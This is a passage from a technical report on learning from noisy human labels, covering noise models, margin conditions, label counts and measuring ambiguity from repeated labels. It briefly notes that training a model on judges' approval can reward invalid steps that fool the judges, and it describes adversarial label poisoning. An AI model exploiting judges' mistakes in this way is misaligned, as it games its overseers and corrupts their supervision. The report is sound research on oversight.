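The geography statements are all true, so t(x) = 1 for each. The relative signal strength is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 for the Pacific, 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for Nigeria, and 0 for Reno, where the judges are wrong more often than right. Under random classification noise, the relative signal strength is 1 − 2ρ for every item, the same factor by which the gaps between classifiers shrank earlier.

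The test leads to a bound that holds for any classifier and any positive number κ:

extra error against the target ≤ (share of items with relative signal strength at or below κ) + (excess risk on the pool's labels) / κ

"Extra error" is the error beyond the lowest achievable. The proof splits the items into two groups. On an item with signal strength above κ, a wrong prediction that adds some amount of error against the target also adds at least κ times that amount against the pool's labels. Dividing the excess risk by κ therefore gives an upper bound on the error from mistakes in this group. The bound counts all the remaining items as wrong.

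In the division example, the relative signal strength is 0.8 on 95% of steps and 0 on the other 5%. With κ just below 0.8, a classifier whose excess risk is 0.8 percentage points has an extra error of at most about 5% + 1% = 6%. More labels shrink the 1% but not the 5%. Items like Nigeria stay in the first group only if κ is below 0.1, which multiplies the excess risk by more than ten. With a higher κ, the bound counts them all as errors. As the number of labels grows, κ can move towards zero, until the bound counts only the items on which the judges' majority is wrong or evenly split.

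In the worst case, a cleverer learner couldn't beat the floor by much. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues prove that for any method that uses only noisy labels, some problem of this kind leaves an extra error of at least ε/2, or 2.5% in the example. The bound is half of ε because a learner that knew which items were misleading could guess at random on them and get half right. They conclude that ignoring the noise is close to the best possible strategy. This doesn't contradict the loss correction above, which uses flip rates that noisy labels alone don't provide.

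Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues also tested the idea on CIFAR-10N, a set of photographs in ten categories labeled by real people. In its noisiest version, about 40% of the labels are wrong. They trained one simple classifier on the correct labels and another on the noisy ones. From comparing the two classifiers' predictions, they conjectured that the judges' most common answer is wrong on at most 4% of images. A simple classifier that treated the noisy labels as correct reached 95.7% accuracy, using features from a network that had learned about images without any labels. When they instead trained a whole network on noisy labels, it fitted the mistakes and got worse as the noise increased.

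This is good evidence that a high noise rate can be harmless, but photographs are close to the best case. They are easy to supervise, and with ten categories, mistakes can be spread over nine wrong labels so that none is more common than the right one. With only two labels, every mistake is the same wrong label. Estimating the 4% also required a full set of correct labels.

### Errors that somebody chooses

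Some mistakes are deliberate. In one model that Diochnos describes, an adversary gets access to each label with probability ρ and can flip it or leave it alone. Learning is no harder in this model than with random noise at the same rate, because the adversary can't choose which labels it gets access to, and any label it leaves alone is correct. Leaving a label alone instead of flipping it gives the target one fewer disagreement with the labels and gives any rival at most one fewer, so the target keeps its lead.

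An adversary that can replace the item as well as the label is far more dangerous. No learner can guarantee an error below ε once the adversary controls a share ε/(1 + ε) of the examples, which is 4.8% for ε = 0.05. Suppose two rules differ on a single item that comes up 5% of the time, and the adversary always submits that item with the wrong label. When the adversary controls 4.8% of the examples, the item arrives equally often with each label, so the data look the same whichever rule is correct.

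An attacker can also do more damage with fewer flips by choosing which labels to flip. To make the majority wrong on 5% of items, an attacker needs to flip just over half the labels on those items, or slightly more than 2.5% of all labels. If 30% of labels were flipped at random instead, the majority would still be right on every item, given enough labels per item.

The choice of items can cause trouble even when nobody is hostile. Angluin and Laird assume that a reliable process selects the items and a separate, noisy one labels them. That assumption fails when a developer trains a model on the judges' approval, because the model then writes the items. Training rewards invalid steps that the judges accept by mistake, so those steps may become more common. An ε measured at 5% before training could be much higher afterwards.

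### Judges who are not independent

Random classification noise also requires independent mistakes. When judges tend to err on the same items, statisticians express the lost information as an effective number of judges. If k judges label each item and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the effective number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With φ = 0.2, ten judges are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 4.8. The effective number can't exceed 1/φ, which is 5, however many judges are added. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an effective number of about 2.2 for a panel of nine language models, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports about 3.5 for a panel of ten. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number describes how precisely the panel's average is known and doesn't predict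 how often its majority is right.

Even judges who never confer can have correlated errors. In the division example, the correlation is about 0.2 only because the division steps fool most people and the other steps don't, so it is a result of the error floor.

The number of different judges matters even when each item gets only one label. Suppose 1,000 people are each wrong about a different, randomly scattered 10% of items and never change their minds. If a developer draws a new person for every label, the flip rate is about 0.1 on every item, and the learner's error shrinks to zero. If one person labels everything, 10% of the labels are still wrong, but the flip rate is 1 on a tenth of the items, and the learner ends with an error of 10%. If the same five people voted on every item, that error would fall to about 1%. A developer who labels a whole dataset with one language model is in the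 same position as one who uses a single person.

### Which tasks could meet these conditions

Task A is the easiest to check. If a proof checker shows that the majority was wrong on 20 of 400 steps, ε is about 5%, plus or minus 2 percentage points. The developer can also see whether the mistakes cluster in one type of step.

**For task B, the noise depends heavily on who the raters are.** If the target is a population's majority preference, a rater drawn at random from that population can't have a flip rate above one half. If the raters come from elsewhere, ε is the share of pairs on which their majority preference differs from the population's.

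Task C is missing from the table below because nobody can measure its flip rates without an answer key. The idea of unlimited data also makes little sense for this task, because companies publish only a handful of such risk assessments and each new model may differ from the last in important ways.

| Condition | What it permits | What it guarantees with unlimited labels | Where it could plausibly hold |
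|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise, ρ < 1/2 | The same chance of error on every label | The learner ends at the target, or at the best classifier in its class | Task A, for slips such as misclicks |
| Class-conditional noise, ρ₀ + ρ₁ < 1 | Judges who are uniformly lenient or strict, even if the majority is wrong | The learner ends at the target after a correction that uses the flip rates | Task A, within one type of step, after an audit |
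| Instance-dependent noise, flip rate below 1/2 on every item | Easy and hard items | A flexible learner ends at the target, if the item settles it | Task A on routine steps; task B with representative raters |
| Instance-dependent noise, flip rate above 1/2 on a share ε of items | Shared error on some items | A flexible learner's error falls to about ε and stays there | Task A, with ε from a checked sample; task B with unrepresentative raters |
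| Malicious flips at random positions, ρ < 1/2 | An adversary who decides whether to flip each label it reaches | The same as random classification noise | Task A with a few hostile judges, if the developer assigns steps at random |
| Malicious items and labels | An adversary who replaces whole examples | No error below ε once the adversary controls a share ε/(1 + ε) | Tasks A and B, if outsiders can submit their own examples |

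## Check how many items are close to a coin flip

If most judges are right on every item, more labels bring the learner closer to the target. The number of labels it needs then depends largely on the label margin, and above all on how many items split the judges almost evenly.

### What a mistake on a near-tie costs

On an item x, a classifier that predicts 1 disagrees with a fresh label with probability 1 − η(x), and one that predicts 0 disagrees with probability η(x). The gap between the two is |2η(x) − 1|, or twice the label margin. A classifier h pays this gap on every item where it departs from the majority answer and pays nothing elsewhere. Its excess risk is therefore

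excess risk of h = E[ |2η(x) − 1| · 1{h(x) ≠ majority answer} ]

where E is the average over items, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false.

In the geography example, departing from the majority adds 0.9 to the expected error on the Pacific item, 0.6 on Reno and only 0.1 on Nigeria. A classifier that marks all three true departs only on Reno, which raises its average error by 0.6/3, the 20 points found earlier. Departing only on Nigeria would raise it by 3.3 points.

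A learner can thus get many near-ties wrong while adding little excess risk. If judges split 51 to 49 on a tenth of the items and the learner picks the minority answer every time, its excess risk is 0.2 percentage points. But if the question has a factual answer and the majority is right, the learner is wrong on a tenth of the items.

Near-ties also do harm indirectly, because their labels are almost random. The learner chooses a classifier by counting disagreements with the labels, and luck on the near-ties can hide a real difference elsewhere. Compare two rivals to the majority classifier, each with an excess risk of one point:

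| | Rival A | Rival B |
|---|---|---|
| Items on which it departs from the majority answer | 1% | 20% |
| How judges split on those items | 100 to 0 | 52.5 to 47.5 |
| Excess risk | 1 point | 1 point |
| Labels needed to expose it, roughly | 100 | 2,000 |

On average, 100 labels include one item that rival A gets wrong, and one is enough to rule A out because no judge ever agrees with A on such an item. With rival B, about 400 of 2,000 labels fall on items where B and the majority classifier disagree. The majority classifier matches about 210 of those labels and B matches about 190. Chance alone typically shifts the gap by about 20 (the square root of 400), which is as large as the gap itself, so even 2,000 labels only begin to separate the two.

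### Three conditions on the label margin

The simplest way to exclude rivals like B is to assume that near-ties don't exist. The **Massart condition** requires, for some fixed γ > 0,

|η(x) − 1/2| ≥ γ for every item x

With γ = 0.25, judges split at least 75 to 25 on every item. Random classification noise satisfies Massart's condition with γ = 1/2 − ρ, but the condition also allows some items to be clearer than others.

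It still rules out a single blurred photograph that splits the judges evenly. The **Tsybakov condition** allows such items but requires them to be rare:

P(|η(x) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ a′ · t^(α/(1−α)) for every t > 0

Here a′ is a constant, and the exponent α (unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha) lies between 0 and 1. A larger α means fewer near-ties. The table shows the limit for three values of α, with a′ set so that the limit reaches 100% at the largest possible margin, 0.5.

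| α | Items with a label margin of 0.1 or less | Items with a label margin of 0.01 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | up to 45% | up to 14% |
| 1/2 | up to 20% | up to 2% |
| 2/3 | up to 4% | up to 0.04% |

The middle row is a useful reference point, because it describes a pool whose label probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning under Tsybakov Noise*, illustrate the difference with the logistic curve, η(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a weighted sum of the item's features. Massart's condition requires z to stay away from zero on every item, which excludes many natural collections of items. Tsybakov's requires only that z is seldom close to zero. (The same curve underlies common models of preference comparisons, so they too imply a value of α.)

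The **Bernstein condition** is about classifiers instead of items. For every classifier h in the learner's class, it requires

P(h(x) ≠ majority answer) ≤ a · (excess risk of h)^α

where a is at least 1 and α can be anything from 0 to 1. In other words, a classifier with a low excess risk must agree with the majority almost everywhere. Rival B is the kind of classifier it limits.

Both of the other conditions imply the Bernstein condition. Under Massart's condition, disagreeing with the majority on an item raises the expected error on that item by at least 2γ, so a classifier with excess risk r can disagree with the majority on at most a fraction r/(2γ) of the items. This is a Bernstein condition with α = 1.

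When Tsybakov's condition holds with α = 1/2, the share of items with a label margin of t or less is at most a′t, for any cutoff t. If h departs from the majority on a share s of the items, then it departs on a share of at least s − a′t where the margin is larger than t, and each of those departures raises the chance of error on that item by more than 2t. The excess risk r is therefore at least 2t(s − a′t). Setting t = s/(2a′) gives r ≥ s²/(2a′), or s ≤ √(2a′r), which is a Bernstein condition with the same α. For evenly spread label probabilities, a′ is 2, so a classifier with an excess risk of one percentage point can depart from the majority on at most 20% of items.

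All three definitions also require the learner's class to contain the majority classifier, and a wide label margin can't make up for its absence. Suppose the judges are unanimous on every item, but the learner can choose only between two rules, one wrong on 20% of items and the other wrong on a different 21%. The rules disagree on 41% of items but their error rates differ by only one percentage point, so telling them apart takes about 4,100 labels, compared with 100 for rival A.

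None of the conditions depends on the target. In the division example from task A, the label margin is 0.4 on ordinary steps and 0.3 on the division steps, so Massart's condition holds with γ = 0.3 and the learner converges quickly to the wrong classifier. If the judges took a short course, after which 55% of them accepted the division steps instead of 80%, the labels would be more accurate, but the label margin on those steps would drop from 0.3 to 0.05. A developer who looked only at the margin would conclude that the course had made the data worse.

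### How many labels each condition saves

Exposing a rival that departs from the majority on a share s of items and has excess risk r takes about s/r² labels. This is where the figures of 100 and 2,000 came from. The learner has to rule out every such rival in its class at once, which multiplies the number by roughly the class's VC dimension d. The VC dimension is the largest number of items that the class can label in every possible way. For a linear rule with 999 features and an adjustable threshold, it is 1,000. So the learner needs about

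d · s / r² labels

The margin conditions help by limiting s. With no condition, s can be as large as 1, and the learner needs d/r² labels. Under Massart's condition, s is at most r/(2γ), or r/γ in the looser form that Hanneke and colleagues use. One factor of r then cancels, so the learner needs d/(γr) labels. Under the Bernstein condition, s is at most a·r^α, so the learner needs a·d/r^(2−α) labels. Equivalently, n labels reduce the excess risk to about (d/n)^(1/(2−α)), ignoring constants.

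This argument is only a sketch, and making it exact for Tsybakov's condition took a long time. In 2006, Massart and Nédélec proved an upper bound for empirical risk minimization that exceeded the known lower bound by a logarithmic factor. Whether any learner could close the gap stayed open for twenty years. In August 2026, Hanneke and colleagues closed it. They proved that the best achievable excess risk, with probability at least 1 − δ, is of order

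((d + log(1/δ)) / n)^(1/(2−α))

Their algorithm sorts items by how noisy they seem. It first discards classifiers that do clearly worse than the best one on a batch of labels. If two of the remaining classifiers still disagree on many items, judges must be close to evenly split on most of those items, since otherwise at least one of the two would have done badly. The algorithm moves the disputed items into a noisier region and repeats the procedure there. At the end, it picks from the class a single classifier that does well in every region.

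The result matters less to developers than to theorists. The algorithm needs a and α in advance, and the proof applies only to enormous datasets. At α = 1/2 and d = 1,000, the number of labels must exceed a multiple of d × 12²⁴, or about 10²⁹. By the older bound, empirical risk minimization needs only about three times as many labels as the optimal rate when r is 0.01. But the exponent 1/(2−α) is now certain to be right, and it makes the conditions easy to compare. The table uses d = 1,000 and omits all constants.

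| Condition | Labels needed | Excess risk of 0.01 | Excess risk of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | d/r | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Massart, γ = 0.25 | d/(γr) | 400,000 | 4 million |
| Tsybakov, α = 1/2 | d/r^1.5 | 1 million | 32 million |
| Agnostic (no condition) | d/r² | 10 million | 1 billion |

Each label here is for a new item. The confidence level hardly matters, because 95% confidence adds only about 3 to the 1,000 in the numerator. The dropped constants can be large, so these numbers are useful for comparing conditions but not for setting a budget. Large neural networks also have such a high VC dimension that the formulas would require more labels than anyone has. The formulas are more informative for a simple classifier trained on features from a fixed network. Task C has only a handful of published risk assessments, too few to meet the label count in any row.

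Massart's condition can hold without reducing the number of labels needed. If the closest items split the judges 50.1 to 49.9, γ is 0.001, and the Massart formula gives 100 million labels for an excess risk of 0.01. The agnostic formula gives 10 million without assuming a noise condition. The Massart formula gives a lower number only when γ is larger than the developer's target excess risk.

The faster rates also apply to average performance over one mixture of items. A developer might instead want a low excess risk in each of 50 branches of mathematics, with one classifier that matches the majority in all of them. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, studied this problem for k sources of data. Without noise, the learner needs about (d + k)/r labels, or 105,000 in this example, so the extra branches cost almost nothing. If a quarter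 of the labels are wrong at random, it needs at least about

d/r + k · min(1/r², d/r)

which is 600,000. The additional cost comes from checking. To find out whether a classifier is good enough in a given branch, the learner has to distinguish an error rate of 25% from one of 26%, and that takes about 1/r² = 10,000 labels per branch.

### A fixed share of exact ties

If the judges split exactly 50 to 50 on a share p of the items, Massart's condition fails because the label margin on those items is zero. Tsybakov's condition also fails, for any a′ and α. The share of items with a label margin of t or less is always at least p, but the condition caps that share at a′ · t^(α/(1−α)), which falls below p when t is small enough, even if p is one in a million.

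The agnostic guarantee still holds because it requires no assumption about the label margin. The learner's excess risk goes to zero, but the guaranteed rate is √(d/n) rather than a faster one.

Ties slow the learner down, again because of luck, even though the identity at the start of this section shows that a wrong prediction on an exact tie doesn't increase expected error. If 5% of items are tied, 10,000 labels include about 500 coin flips. A rival that disagrees with the majority classifier on all the tied items will often match about 22 more or 22 fewer of those labels by chance. A gain of 22 can hide 22 real mistakes on clear items, and with many rivals to choose from, some will be much luckier than that. The harm depends on how the class links predictions on tied items to predictions on clear ones. If the learner can change its predictions on tied items without changing any others,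 luck on the ties does no harm.

The agnostic formula is too pessimistic when only a few items are tied. Hanneke and colleagues use the fact that a very noisy region containing a share p of the items adds an excess risk of about √(p·d/n), not √(d/n). In terms of the earlier formula, s is at most p + r/γ if the remaining items have a label margin of at least γ. With γ = 0.25 and d = 1,000, this gives:

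| Items exactly tied | Labels for an excess risk of 0.01 | Labels for an excess risk of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400,000 | 4 million |
| 1% | 500,000 | 14 million |
| 5% | 900,000 | 54 million |
| 30% | 3.4 million | 304 million |

So a small share of ties does little harm at modest accuracy, even though it formally violates both conditions. Ties start to dominate once p exceeds r/γ, which is 4% in the first column and 0.4% in the second.

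The same reasoning works for near-ties. A developer can pick one cutoff t and estimate the share q of items with a label margin of t or less. Then s is at most q + r/t. A sample of items is enough to estimate q, though no sample can prove that near-ties are absent or show how common they are at arbitrarily small margins. For example, if judges split more evenly than 60 to 40 on a tenth of the items, then with t = 0.1 and r = 0.01, s is at most 0.1 + 0.01/0.1 = 0.2, and the learner needs about 2 million labels for an excess risk of 0.01.

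Task B is the most likely to have a large q. A dataset with many pairs like the two resignation letters could have 30% near-ties or more. Dropping exactly tied pairs from training wouldn't raise the excess risk, because no prediction on them is better than any other, but a developer can't identify them from one label per pair.

### Enough labels, but too much computing

So far we have assumed that the learner can always find the classifier in its class that disagrees with the fewest labels. It can try each one if the class has a thousand classifiers, but if the class is infinite, the search may be infeasible even with enough labels.

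Theorists have studied this mostly for halfspaces. A halfspace is a rule that multiplies each feature of an item by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the number of features and the accuracy required. What efficient algorithms can guarantee for halfspaces, whatever the distribution of items, depends heavily on the noise:

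| Noise | Error rate that an efficient algorithm can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Random classification noise | As close as desired to the best possible |
| Massart | As close as desired to the highest flip rate on any item |
| Agnostic | Probably little better than guessing |

The guarantee in the second row is much weaker than it looks. Suppose judges depart from the majority answer 1% of the time on 99% of items and 40% of the time on the remaining 1%. The best possible error rate is about 1.4%, but the efficient guarantee is only 40%, because the hardest 1% of items determines it. Researchers posed the problem in the 1980s, but nobody found an efficient algorithm with even this guarantee until 2019.

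Probably no efficient algorithm for learning halfspaces with Massart noise can guarantee an error rate below a constant fraction of the highest flip rate, even when the best possible rate is close to zero. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) proves this on the assumption that a problem called Learning with Errors is hard. The problem is to tell whether the answers to a long list of equations were computed from the same secret numbers, with a small error added to each, or are random. The proof turns the equations into labelled items, whose labels follow a halfspace with Massart noise if there is a secret and are almost unrelated to the items if there isn't. An efficient learner that achieved a low error rate could therefore be used to tell the two cases apart, which would solve a problem that cryptographers rely on being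 hard.

That assumption came under scrutiny in November 2026, when Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on some lattice problems, the family that includes Learning with Errors. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, the attack exploits the algebraic structure of certain lattices. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for relying on them. The attack doesn't affect the halfspace proof, which uses the unstructured version of Learning with Errors.

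However, the proof allows an arbitrary and possibly contrived distribution of items. If the features follow a bell curve in every direction and the halfspace's boundary passes through the centre of the data, efficient algorithms can approach the best error rate under Massart noise. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) explains that the running time for other halfspaces grows somewhat faster than any polynomial. Agnostic noise is harder to handle, and *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) describes strong computational barriers that remain even with bell-curve features.

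*Efficient Proper Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces* (Neeman, 2026) gives a more encouraging result for yes-or-no features that are independent and equally likely to take either value. Its agnostic algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of features for any fixed accuracy. The learner must be able to make up its own items and ask for their labels. A developer could do that with paid judges, but the features of real replies and proofs are neither independent nor evenly balanced.

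In practice, developers minimise a smooth surrogate loss, which gives partial credit for being nearly right, instead of counting disagreements. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) shows that for smooth surrogates of the usual kind, the excess risk can be as large as roughly the square root of the excess surrogate loss. So to guarantee an excess risk of at most 0.01, the learner has to get the surrogate loss within about 0.0001 of its minimum.

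The label margin also helps here, as squared error shows. If the labels are coded as −1 and 1, the best prediction for an item is 2η(x) − 1. A prediction with the wrong sign misses this value by at least |2η(x) − 1|, so its excess squared error is at least (2η(x) − 1)². Under Massart's condition, |2η(x) − 1| is at least 2γ, so the excess risk is at most the excess squared error divided by 2γ. With γ = 0.25, getting within 0.005 of the minimum squared error keeps the excess risk to at most 0.01. Without the margin, the squared error would have to be fifty times closer to the minimum. The hardness result still holds, because the predictor that minimizes the surrogate loss may lie outside the learner's class, or the learner may fail to find it.

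### The other margin

Two papers from 2025 report much better efficient algorithms for "margin halfspaces" with Massart noise. "Margin" in these papers means the geometric margin, which is the distance between an item and the classifier's decision boundary, rather than the label margin. The papers assume that every item is at least some fixed distance from the boundary. The papers' symbol for this distance is γ, but γ is also used for the label margin in this subject, so this report uses g for the distance.

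An item's label margin can be unrelated to its distance from the classifier's boundary. Suppose the task is to say whether a written number is greater than 100, and the classifier's only feature is the number itself. A clearly printed 101 is next to the boundary, but every judge gives the same answer, so its label margin is as large as possible. If half the judges misread a smudged 900 as 90, its label margin is zero even though it is far from the boundary.

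*A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis, 2025) assumes a geometric margin of at least g and flip rates bounded below one half. Its algorithm needs about 1/(g²r²) labels, where r is now the permitted error above the highest flip rate and the features are scaled so that every item has length 1. For g = 0.1 and r = 0.01, that is a million labels. The best earlier efficient algorithm needed about 1/(g⁴r³), or ten billion. With unlimited computing time, about 1/(g²r), or 10,000, would be enough, and the learner would get within r of the best possible error rate instead of the highest flip rate. In these formulas, 1/g² replaces the VC dimension, so a wider geometric margin reduces the number of labels needed, as a simpler class would.

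Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, independently reached the same number of labels with a very simple algorithm. It takes one labelled item at a time and adjusts the weights of the current halfspace, dividing each adjustment by the item's distance from the current boundary plus g. Dividing by the distance stops items far from the boundary from dominating the adjustments, so the procedure comes closer to counting mistakes, which the learner wants to minimise. Adding g prevents enormous jumps when an item lies almost on the boundary. The number of labels matches the best known for efficient algorithms under random classification noise, although Massart noise is harder to handle.

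The geometric margin and the label margin do increase together in some models. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also study a case where the highest permitted flip rate falls as an item gets further from the true boundary. This fits judges who hesitate over borderline items but are confident about extreme ones. If the label probability follows the logistic curve above, with z as the signed distance from the boundary, a geometric margin of 0.1 guarantees a label margin of about 0.025, since η is 0.525 at that distance. The paper's algorithm for this case needs about 1/(g²r⁴) labels, or ten billion for the same g and r.

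Outside such models, one margin is not evidence for the other. An item's distance from a trained classifier's boundary depends on the features and the classifier's weights, and the classifier may place every item far from the boundary. Developers often read that distance as confidence, which would make the smudged 900 one of the most confident cases. To estimate an item's label margin, a developer needs several judges to label that item.

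## Measure ambiguity from repeated labels

To measure label margins, a developer asks many judges about the same items. The procedure is short:

1. Draw a random sample of items from the source that the guarantee has to cover. A developer who will train on replies to ordinary users should sample such replies, not the trickiest cases from a test set.
2. Collect k labels per item from judges drawn at random from the pool, who don't see one another's answers.
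3. Estimate η(x) as the share of the k labels that are 1.
4. For each cutoff t, plot the share of items whose estimated label margin is t or less.
5. Compare the curve with the conditions. Under Massart's condition, the true curve stays at zero until t reaches γ. Under Tsybakov's, it shrinks towards zero with t, and the speed gives α. If halving t halves the share, α is 1/2, and if halving t cuts the share to a quarter, α is 2/3. A curve that levels off above zero means that some items are exact ties, and both conditions fail.

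Those shapes belong to the true label probabilities. The plotted curve uses estimates, and with few labels per item it can look completely different.

### How many labels each item needs

With one label per item, the estimate of η(x) is always 0 or 1. Every item looks unanimous, so we can't estimate the margin from the labels alone.

Three labels per item are not much better. Suppose two datasets each have equal numbers of yes and no labels overall. In the first, judges split 75 to 25 on every item. In the second, they are unanimous on a quarter of the items and split evenly on the rest. Massart's condition holds in the first dataset with γ = 0.25 but fails on three quarters of the items in the second. Yet with three judges per item, both datasets show full agreement on 43.75% of items and a two-to-one split on 56.25%, so labeling more items this way could not tell them apart. This matters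 because, as *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports, most annotation tasks use only three to five raters per item.

An item's irreducible error is the probability that a new label differs from the majority answer, which is the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x). The plug-in estimate of this error is the share of collected labels that are in the minority. It is too low on average, because whichever answer gets more labels in the sample counts as the majority, even if it does so by chance. Suppose five judges each independently choose between two answers with probability 0.5. Of the 32 equally likely outcomes, 2 are 5–0 splits, 10 are 4–1 and 20 are 3–2, so the average minority share is 0.31, while the true error is 0.5.

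| Labels per item | Chance that a coin flip looks unanimous | Average plug-in error, coin flip (truth 0.50) | Average plug-in error, 75/25 item (truth 0.25) | Standard error of η(x), coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 50 | almost 0 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

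Clear items can also look ambiguous. If 90% of judges agree on an item's label and 10% choose the other, five judges picked at random will still split 3–2 about 8% of the time.

A hundred labels per item are enough to sort items at a cutoff of 0.1, which corresponds to a 60/40 split. The labels will split 60/40 or closer for about 96% of items that are exact ties, 17% of items whose true split is 65/35, and 2% of those at 70/30. A hundred labels are not enough for a cutoff of 0.01, because a developer would need 2,500 per item to bring the standard error down to 0.01.

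The left end of the curve is misleading. Exact ties should make it level off above zero, but with 100 labels their estimated margins are scattered between 0 and about 0.1. The plotted curve therefore keeps falling, and near the bottom halving t roughly halves the share, as it would under Tsybakov's condition with α = 1/2. Below about two standard errors, or 0.1, the curve mostly reflects sampling error, and the remaining range, from 0.1 to 0.5, is too short to determine α.

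So a more realistic goal is to estimate one number, the share q of items with a label margin of 0.1 or less, and put it into the earlier formula for near-ties. With 400 items and 100 labels each, an estimate of 10% is accurate to within about 3 percentage points. If none of the 400 items is a near-tie, the true share could still be as high as 0.75%. That share is harmless if the target excess risk is 0.01, but it could account for most of the data needed to reach 0.001.

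### Estimating the lowest achievable error rate

Averaged over all items, the irreducible error is the error rate of the Bayes classifier, which no other classifier can beat. It equals one half minus the average label margin. This average doesn't show how the margins are distributed. A 20% error rate could come from an 80/20 split on every item, or from exact ties on 40% of items and unanimous labels on the rest.

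A low achievable error rate does limit the share of near-ties, though. Every item with a label margin of t or less contributes an error of at least 1/2 − t, so such items can make up at most a share (lowest error rate)/(1/2 − t). If the lowest achievable error rate is 4%, at most 10% of items have a label margin of 0.1 or less. Any trained classifier's error rate on fresh labels is an upper limit on the lowest rate, and measuring it takes only one label per item. If the classifier's error rate is low enough, it shows that near-ties are rare. A high error rate is inconclusive, because the classifier may simply have learned the task poorly.

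Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, worked out how far the plug-in estimate can fall short. If every item has a label margin of at least c, the average shortfall with k labels per item is at most

(1 − 4c²) / (8ck)

For c = 0.25, that is 0.075 with five labels and less than 0.004 with a hundred. Without a minimum margin, the shortfall may shrink only in proportion to 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many labels. The plug-in estimate is therefore most reliable when there is little ambiguity.

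The paper's main method deals with a different problem, in which the available probabilities are distorted. They might be doctors' stated confidence, a language model's probabilities or the votes of a pool that is more hesitant than the one of interest. Ushio and colleagues call these corrupted soft labels. The method also needs one ordinary yes-or-no label per item from the right pool, and it has three steps:

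1. Sort the items by their soft labels.
2. Replace the soft labels with a sequence of probabilities that never decreases and comes as close as possible, in squared error, to the yes-or-no labels. This is called isotonic calibration.
3. Average the smaller of each probability and its complement.

Suppose five items have soft labels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and their yes-or-no labels are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third yes-or-no labels are out of order, so the calibration replaces both with their average and returns 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The estimated lowest possible error rate is (0.5 + 0.5)/5, or 20%. Five items are far too few for a real estimate, but with n items the estimate's error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^(1/3), up to a constant factor.

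The guarantee assumes that an item with a higher true probability always has a higher soft label. The soft labels may all be too close to 0.5 or too far from it, as long as this order holds. Good calibration alone is not enough. If half the labels are yes, giving every item a soft label of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but the estimated error would be 50% even if every item were clear. If each soft label is the average of a small number of votes, k, chance will put some items in the wrong order. The bound then has an extra term proportional to 1/√k, which adding more items doesn't remove.

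The assumption also fails when judges share an error. In the geography example, 55% of judges accept the statement about Nigeria and 20% accept the one about Reno, but both statements are true. No order-preserving rule can turn one true value into two different soft labels. The method can correct a pool of judges that is too hesitant, but not one that usually gets some items wrong.

Developers can also use repeated labels to estimate flip rates without an answer key, as Hanada and Futami (2026) show in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*. Two judges label the same items, and the developer uses a model's scores to split the items into two groups that differ in how often the true answer is yes. In each group, the developer counts how often the first judge says yes, how often the second does and how often both do. These six numbers determine six unknowns: two flip rates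 for each judge and the share of items in each group whose true answer is yes.

This gets around the earlier result that noisy labels alone don't determine the flip rates, but only by assuming that the judges' mistakes are independent given the true answer. Under that assumption, any agreement beyond chance is due to the true answer. In the division example, judges also agree because the same steps fool them, and the calculation would treat that agreement as evidence that they are right. The developer must also assume that judges are more likely to say yes when yes is correct than when it isn't, because reversing every inferred true answer would fit the data equally well.

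### CIFAR-10H: photographs

For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected repeated labels for all 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. Each of 2,571 online workers labeled 200 images. Removing 14 workers who failed the attention checks left 511,400 labels, between 47 and 63 per image. The researchers chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are blurry and some lie close to the border between two categories, which makes people disagree more.

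Ushio and colleagues turned this into a binary task, classifying each image as animal or vehicle, and found the two classes very well separated. A neural network gets only 0.05% of these images wrong according to the original CIFAR-10 labels. By the limit above, at most one image in 800 has a label margin of 0.1 or less. A single evenly split image would violate Massart's condition, but Tsybakov's is plausible here. So few near-ties would barely affect the number of labels a learner needs.

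That limit applies to the original labels, not to the workers' labels in CIFAR-10H. When Ushio and colleagues used the workers' votes to calculate the lowest achievable error, the result was higher than the 0.05% error the network had already reached, which would be impossible if both figures described the same labels. The original labels began as search terms for full-size pictures, whereas the workers were less certain because they saw only shrunken versions. Isotonic calibration brought the estimate down to a reasonable level.

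The result generalises to other CIFAR-10 images because the sample is the entire test set. But it does not extend to harder questions about the same images, because a judge who easily tells an animal from a truck may still hesitate between a cat and a dog.

### ChaosNLI: what follows from a sentence

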